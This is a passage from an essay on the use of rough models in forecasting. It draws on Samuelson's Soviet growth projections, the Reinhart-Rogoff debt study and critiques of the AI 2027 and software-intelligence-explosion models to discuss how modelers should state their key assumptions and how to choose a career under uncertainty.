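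Starting from half of American output, the Soviet economy had to grow about 1.9 to 2.9% a year faster than the American economy to catch up by those first dates. At that pace, its output would have reached 73 to 89% of America's by 1980. But *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that textbooks of the period kept the ratio constant for two decades while still describing the Soviet economy as growing faster, which would have raised the ratio.

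Samuelson's graph made the forecast look more careful than it was. It appeared to allow for uncertainty by showing a range of growth rates for each country. But according to Cafe Hayek (2006), the lowest Soviet rate was higher than the highest American rate, so every combination led to the Soviet economy eventually overtaking the American one.

Economists disagree about whether a formal model was to blame. Brad DeLong has defended the optimism as a reasonable extension of the standard growth model, in which output is

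Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labor and A is technological and organizational competence. Bryan Caplan disputes this defense in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. The equation does include diminishing returns to capital. If α is one third and nothing else changes, an economy that doubles the share of output it invests ends up only 41% larger, which would take it from half of America's output to 71%. To draw level through investment alone, it would have to quadruple that share. Extending a gap in growth rates for decades is closer to trend extrapolation, so the example counts against trend lines at least as much as against toy models.

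Levy and Peart attribute the optimism partly to assuming that the Soviet economy was efficient and leaving out its institutions. Marginal Revolution reports their finding that the more descriptive and tentative textbooks of Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner avoided the mistake. Levy and Peart credit the two writers' doubts about simple theories that lack institutional detail. This is the best evidence for JWS's point, since writers who relied less on a simple theory did better. But judgment also failed when Samuelson went beyond what his equations required. Caplan recalls in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* that Samuelson's 1989 edition still said a command economy "can function and even thrive".

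The other counterexample, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, is a set of historical averages rather than a toy model. It reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Herndon, Ash and Pollin recalculated the average in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013) and found growth of 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some available data, weighted the countries unusually, and made a spreadsheet error that dropped several countries from the average. New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff* calls the spreadsheet error the most painful of the three faults but the least important. Even a correct average would show only an association, because slow growth can also cause high debt.

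The harm is easier to trace in this case. In LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, Pollin lists politicians who cited the paper in support of austerity, including Paul Ryan in the United States, George Osborne in Britain and Olli Rehn at the European Commission. They might have favored austerity anyway, but the paper gave them a precise threshold and a negative growth figure, which carry more authority than a general belief that heavy debt hurts growth.

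The error lasted three years because outsiders couldn't check the calculation. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the results, and Pollin at first assumed the mistake was his. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their spreadsheets in April 2013, which explained the discrepancy. By contrast, because the code for the *AI 2027* model was public, titotal published the critique of it within three months of its release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, says the way to get such thoughtful criticism is to post a wrong answer at length and then improve it in response.

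Neither example shows that a poor model is always worse than none. If a model's errors are unbiased and independent of the forecaster's, adding the model improves the forecast as long as its weight is less than twice the optimal weight. Suppose a forecaster's judgment has a standard error of 5 years and the model has one of 20. The model's optimal weight is 25/425, or about 6%, so any weight below about 12% helps, though only slightly. A weight of 50% would double the forecaster's standard error to about 10 years. So Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that even a weak model can improve on intuition, and titotal is right that taking one too seriously can leave people worse off than having none.

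### Choosing without a good forecast

Suppose the student can either start a job in AI policy now or spend the years until 2030 at law school. Law school turns out worse by two units of career value if advanced AI arrives before 2030, and the job turns out worse by one unit if it arrives later. The job is then the better choice if the chance that advanced AI arrives before 2030 is above one in three.

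Gregory Lewis, another commenter on titotal's critique, suggested that people who want less shoddy models should use many different ones, including some in which progress slows or stalls, and give very little weight to the *AI 2027* model. If the student's other models together give a 25% chance of an early arrival, adding a model that treats it as certain and giving that model 5% of the weight raises the chance to only 29%. The added model would need more than 11% of the weight to change the decision.

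The difficulty is choosing the models. Four of titotal's six curves are still possible given the data up to November 2026. If the student weights them equally, the chance of a superhuman coder before 2030 is 50% when the required time horizon is 1.5 months and 25% when it is 10 years. The choice between the job and law school then depends on which threshold the student uses. titotal didn't suggest weighting the curves equally, and warned that most of them share the same assumptions, such as that current trends will continue. Adding more curves of that kind would give the ensemble little extra variety.

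titotal advised finding a plan that works reasonably well however AI turns out. For example, the student might work in policy while studying law part-time. The table gives an example of how far each choice could fall short of the best one.

| Choice | AI arrives before 2030 | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy job | 0 | 1 |
| Law school | 2 | 0 |
| Both, part-time | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The part-time plan has the smallest worst-case shortfall and is the best choice on average if the chance of an early arrival is between 20% and 47%.

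But a good compromise may not exist. If the student did both badly, so that the part-time shortfalls were 1.5 and 0.8, then whatever the probability, one of the other choices would be better. Careers in AI governance may be like this. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to influence the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to build expertise first. Doing half of each could achieve very little.

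Lifland mostly agreed with titotal that people should avoid plans that would go badly wrong if AGI came late, but said it is hard to choose a robust plan without at least a vague idea of the probabilities. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance in the next three. It could also mean giving some weight to the views of AI company leaders who expect AGI soon. In the first case, the student should go to law school, and the part-time plan would be a waste.

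Anthony DiGiovanni thinks many of the problems titotal found come from insisting on precise probabilities. DiGiovanni argues that when the evidence is so ambiguous that any single number would be arbitrary, a person should hold a range of probabilities instead, known as imprecise credences. One option is then better than another only if its expected value is higher throughout the range. For a student whose range is 10 to 60%, neither the job nor law school is better, so either is acceptable. With a range of 40 to 70%, the job is better.

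Ryan Greenblatt objected that a range that included every plausible belief would run from almost 0 to almost 1, so the method would rarely settle anything. He thinks people do better in practice by acting on their best estimates, after allowing for errors in their models and for serious downsides. DiGiovanni replied that ranges can be narrower, especially for decisions about nearby goals, and that when the range doesn't settle a decision, people can use other reasons, such as their own interests or concern for those close to them. Those reasons would help the student more than they would help a funder whose only aim is to do the most good. The ends of the range are also hard to justify. If the student's range runs from 32 to 60%, either choice is acceptable, but raising the bottom to 35% makes law school a mistake.

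Avoiding the worse error makes sense only if that error is likely enough. Being unprepared for an early arrival is twice as bad for the student as preparing for one that doesn't happen. But if the chance of an early arrival is only 10%, and the lesser error counts as a loss of 1, the job has an expected loss of 0.9 and law school only 0.2. An error that is twice as bad should decide the matter only if it is more than half as likely as the other one.

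People may also disagree about which error is worse. A government that reacts to a false alarm could lose the public's trust before a real emergency. One commenter, Arepo, worried that people would use forecasts like *AI 2027* to justify further damage to US-China relations. Arepo thought this could raise the risk of a great-power conflict or nuclear war, which both seemed to Arepo more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover.

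### Four lines of code in a 40-page paper

The student knows how rough these probabilities are, but readers of a technical paper may find it harder to judge how rough its estimates are. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A critic on the forum LessWrong said the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The critic feared that 40 pages of economics and a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random from chosen ranges, would make casual readers overestimate the evidence.

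The critic's main example was the limit on how good AI software could become. Davidson and Houlden put this limit at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the learning efficiency of the human brain, which they equate with 4 to 10 years of progress at the recent pace. They asked various people how AI might improve on the brain and by how much. Multiplying the low guesses together gave 4 orders of magnitude, and the high guesses gave 12. They reduced the 12 to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

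One of those guesses was that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain it. Using 3 million as the high guess would raise the upper limit by five orders of magnitude.

Tom Davidson agreed that this guess was "especially ungrounded" and that the simulation should have used a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely. But he defended writing the model down precisely. The model is only four lines of code, and most of the paper is about estimating its inputs. Readers can see how the result follows from those inputs and substitute their own, as some had already done in the comments. Davidson thought leaving out the simulation would have made the predictions worse.

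Davidson also rejected the critic's claim that the paper contained no evidence about how large the explosion could be, and listed what it did contain:

- The returns to research may already be too low to sustain acceleration, in which case the explosion would end early.
- Ten orders of magnitude is more than all the efficiency gains in machine learning so far, so returns could easily fall too low along the way.
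- The paper estimates how far the first automated researchers would be from human learning efficiency.
- Readers can see roughly where some of the estimated gains beyond human level come from.
- The remaining estimates are guesses by people with relevant expertise. Davidson called these particularly untrustworthy but still somewhat informative, because the experts might have found no large improvements and instead found several.

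This is a fair answer to the claim that the paper has no evidence about size. But most of it concerns whether progress would slow before reaching the limit, and it gives little support for the top of the range. Even the lowest limit leaves room for more than three years of progress, so raising the limit would hardly change the 60% figure. The 20% chance of more than ten years depends far more on how high the limit is.

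A simulation can also make guesses look more certain than they are. Suppose five sources of improvement could each add between 0.8 and 2.4 orders of magnitude. Adding the low ends and the high ends separately gives a total range of 4 to 12. If a simulation treats the five guesses as independent, high and low errors partly cancel out, and the range narrows to about 6.2 to 9.8. But if the experts share a mistaken view of AI, their errors will tend to go the same way, and the narrower range will be wrong. Davidson and Houlden avoided this problem by combining the ends directly, although that can't correct for ranges that were too narrow to begin with.

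After the exchange, Davidson removed "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of working out exactly how big an explosion would be. Davidson also added warnings that guesswork significantly influenced the results and that some gains could exceed the upper estimates. The paper had already called its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers thought they were excessive.

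### What readers of the headline need to know

Specialists may need such warnings less. Davidson found titotal's objections to *AI 2027* unsurprising, because nobody should expect a forecast of superintelligence to rest on firm evidence. But someone who hears a date on a podcast may not know that, and won't see a caveat on page 20. Saying only that the model is uncertain doesn't help much either, since that is true of every forecast.

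Stating the weakest important assumption alongside the result would be more useful. Davidson and Houlden could say there is a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year if their guess about the limits of software is roughly right. *AI 2027* could have attached a similar condition, about its 10% assumption, to its earliest dates. Readers can understand such a condition without knowing how the model works.

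Modelers should also say how much the result changes when that assumption changes, and how much the model changed their minds, so that readers don't count the same belief twice. When modelers revise a forecast, they should show the old one next to the new one and explain the change, which Samuelson never did for his readers.

A forecaster who thinks most people underestimate AI may worry that stating the assumption this openly will give them an excuse to ignore the warning. Hiding it carries a similar risk, because people who take an early date as a firm prediction may see any later revision as a retreat, as some reporters did with *AI 2027*.
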